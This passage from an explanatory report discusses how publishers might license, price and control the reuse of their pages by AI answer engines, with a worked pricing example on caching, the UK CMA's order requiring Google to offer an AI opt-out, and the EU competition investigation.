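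**Really Simple Licensing** (RSL) is a standard that lets publishers state licensing terms in robots.txt, where bots can read them. It was launched in September 2025 by a nonprofit whose founders include a co-creator of RSS, the news feed format. Publishers can ask for payment per crawl or per inference, meaning each time a model uses the page to produce an answer. Per-inference payment would cover reuse from a cache, but the publisher would have to rely on the AI company's count. A company that ignores robots.txt can also ignore the payment terms.

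**Revenue sharing** gives publishers part of what the engine earns. Perplexity first offered, in 2024, to share advertising revenue from answers that cited a participating publisher. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a subscription costing $5 a month, and promised publishers 80% of the revenue. It said it would base payments on people's visits to publishers' sites, citations in its answers, and the actions of its AI agents. A citation counts whether the page came from a cache or a live fetch, so storage doesn't reduce the payment. A page the model reads but doesn't cite could earn nothing.

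**A flat licence** pays a fixed sum for a period and needs no count. It suits a standing index, where nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. The publisher takes the risk that use will grow faster than expected, and small publishers may never receive an offer. A licence can also restrict the publisher. Publishers who sign Google's new deals can't opt out of AI indexing, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026).

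### One fetch and 500 answers

Suppose 500 people ask an answer engine about the heat-pump tests in one day, and the engine uses the magazine's page for every answer. One user in a hundred clicks through, so the magazine gets five visits. At hypothetical prices, the magazine charges 1 cent per fetch or 0.2 cents per answer, or earns 3 cents in advertising from each visit.

| Basis of payment | Engine fetches once and reuses the copy | Engine fetches live for every answer |
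|---|---|---|
| Per fetch, at 1 cent | $0.01 | $5.00 |
| Per answer, at 0.2 cents | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Per visit, at 3 cents | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Only the payment per fetch depends on storage, and it varies by a factor of 500. It gives the engine's operator a reason to keep pages longer. If the questions came evenly over 24 hours, an engine that kept each copy for half an hour, as OpenAI's did in the tests by Chen and colleagues, would fetch the page up to 48 times, at a cost of up to 48 cents. An engine that kept the copy all day would cost its operator one cent, but it might keep repeating an error after the magazine had corrected it.

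The magazine could raise its price. Suppose that without the answer engine, 75 of the 500 people would have found the article through an ordinary search and opened it, earning the magazine $2.25. It now earns 15 cents from visits, so it needs another $2.10 to be no worse off. It could make this up by charging 0.42 cents per answer or $2.10 for the single fetch. But the magazine has to set the fetch price before it knows whether the copy will serve 500 people or one, and nobody would pay $2.10 to answer one question.

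A contract could solve this if the price of a fetch included a limited right to reuse the page, such as for one hour or in 100 answers. The time limit would be fairly easy to check by changing the page and asking about it again, as Chen and colleagues did. Checking the answer limit would require an audit of the company's records, because canary tokens can show that a copy is in use but not how often.

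### Controls on reuse

Some tools, unlike robots.txt, concern what a company may do with a page's text once it has it.

Search engines already read a few such instructions in a page's code. Google's nosnippet tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, but also removes the extract under the page's link in ordinary results. A related tag, max-snippet, limits the length of the extract. Microsoft said in 2023 that Bing would also use the noarchive tag from *Field v. Google* to keep pages out of its chat answers. None of these tags makes a search company delete the page from its index, and they work only with companies that choose to support them.

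The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for robots.txt and HTTP caching, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. Its drafts would let site owners state their preferences in robots.txt or in a Content-Usage header sent with each page. These preferences suit stored pages better than ordinary robots.txt rules do, because they concern how a page is used and so remain relevant after the bot has left. The 2025 drafts let site owners express separate preferences about training and search, but writing an answer from a retrieved page doesn't clearly fall under either. The training-only signal that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to honour in October 2026 leaves the same gap.

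Following these preferences would be voluntary, although in Europe a machine-readable refusal can have legal effect. A related IETF draft on good crawler behaviour recommends that crawlers identify themselves, but Chen and colleagues list it as expired in their references.

In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, called AISTRAL, in which publishers serve passages themselves. The magazine would run a server that holds its articles as separate passages, claims and tables, each with its source and terms of use. A directory would list the subjects each publisher covers but hold none of the text. When someone asked about heat pumps, the AI agent would find the magazine's address in the directory, request relevant passages from its server, and write the answer from those.

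The magazine would then receive a request for each question and could charge for it. In tests of a prototype, the system answered up to 4.2 times as many questions correctly as an agent that searched the public web, and moved 2.9 to 41 times less data per query. The tests did not examine whether AI companies would give up their own indexes, which are a large part of their advantage over competitors. The design also allows caching at any point. If an AI company stored the passages it received, the magazine would again receive one request for many answers, so AISTRAL would still need a rule about reuse.

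### Britain's order to Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has ordered Google to let publishers refuse AI answers without harming their place in ordinary search. The CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which allowed it to set rules for the company's conduct. It imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026.

Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), publishers can withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and grounding. Grounding is the CMA's term for basing an AI answer on retrieved content or checking it against that content. The refusal can cover Google's AI search features and products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for refusing. It must also attribute content clearly in its AI features and tell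 publishers how often their pages appear there and how many clicks they get.

The order lets the magazine's publisher allow one use of Google's stored copy of a page and refuse another, which a rule about storage or crawling couldn't do. Google doesn't have to delete the copy, because ordinary search needs it and the magazine wants it kept.

Google began testing an opt-out switch in Search Console, its tool for site owners, on the day of the decision and made it available worldwide on 31 August. A site that opts out gets no impressions or traffic from Google's AI features, but its ordinary ranking doesn't change, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Google told the CMA that it couldn't remove content already in its models, PPC Land reports, so publishers can opt out only of future training.

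Publishers have been slow to use Google's AI opt-out. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and other features together, so a publisher can't refuse one and keep the rest. Many had asked for separate controls, but the CMA did not find the case for them convincing at this stage. Publishers also lacked figures on clicks. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off."

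According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December to provide the click data and otherwise comply, and another three months to build controls for individual pages. In early December it was unclear whether Google had met the deadline. Google had also not said whether publishers outside the UK would get the same data.

Even with good data, opting out may not bring readers back. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole overview from the page, but if only the magazine opts out, Google can still write an overview from other sites and show it above the magazine's link. The 39.8% is therefore a poor guide to what one publisher would gain by opting out.

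### The European investigation

The EU has not yet ordered anything similar, but the European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices*, the Commission is concerned that Google does not pay publishers appropriately for using their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that publishers cannot refuse this use without losing access to Google Search.

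Google's worldwide switch addresses part of the second concern. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026 asking whether they planned to use the switch and what would persuade them to. If publishers reply that they would lose too many readers by opting out, the Commission could conclude that the switch doesn't give them a real choice.

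In a separate decision in July 2026, the EU fined Google 460 million euros under the Digital Markets Act and ordered changes to nine of its search services. The decision made no finding about AI Overviews (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

In October, five French publishing and digital-marketing groups added to the Commission's investigation by filing a complaint about the launch of AI Overviews and AI Mode in France that summer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement gives no traffic figures, though the groups say they are submitting evidence to the Commission. The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

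Payment could become the main difference between the British and European approaches. The CMA's order gives publishers a right to refuse but sets no price, although the CMA says it will work on further measures for "a fair exchange of value" if necessary. In France, a press association has asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).
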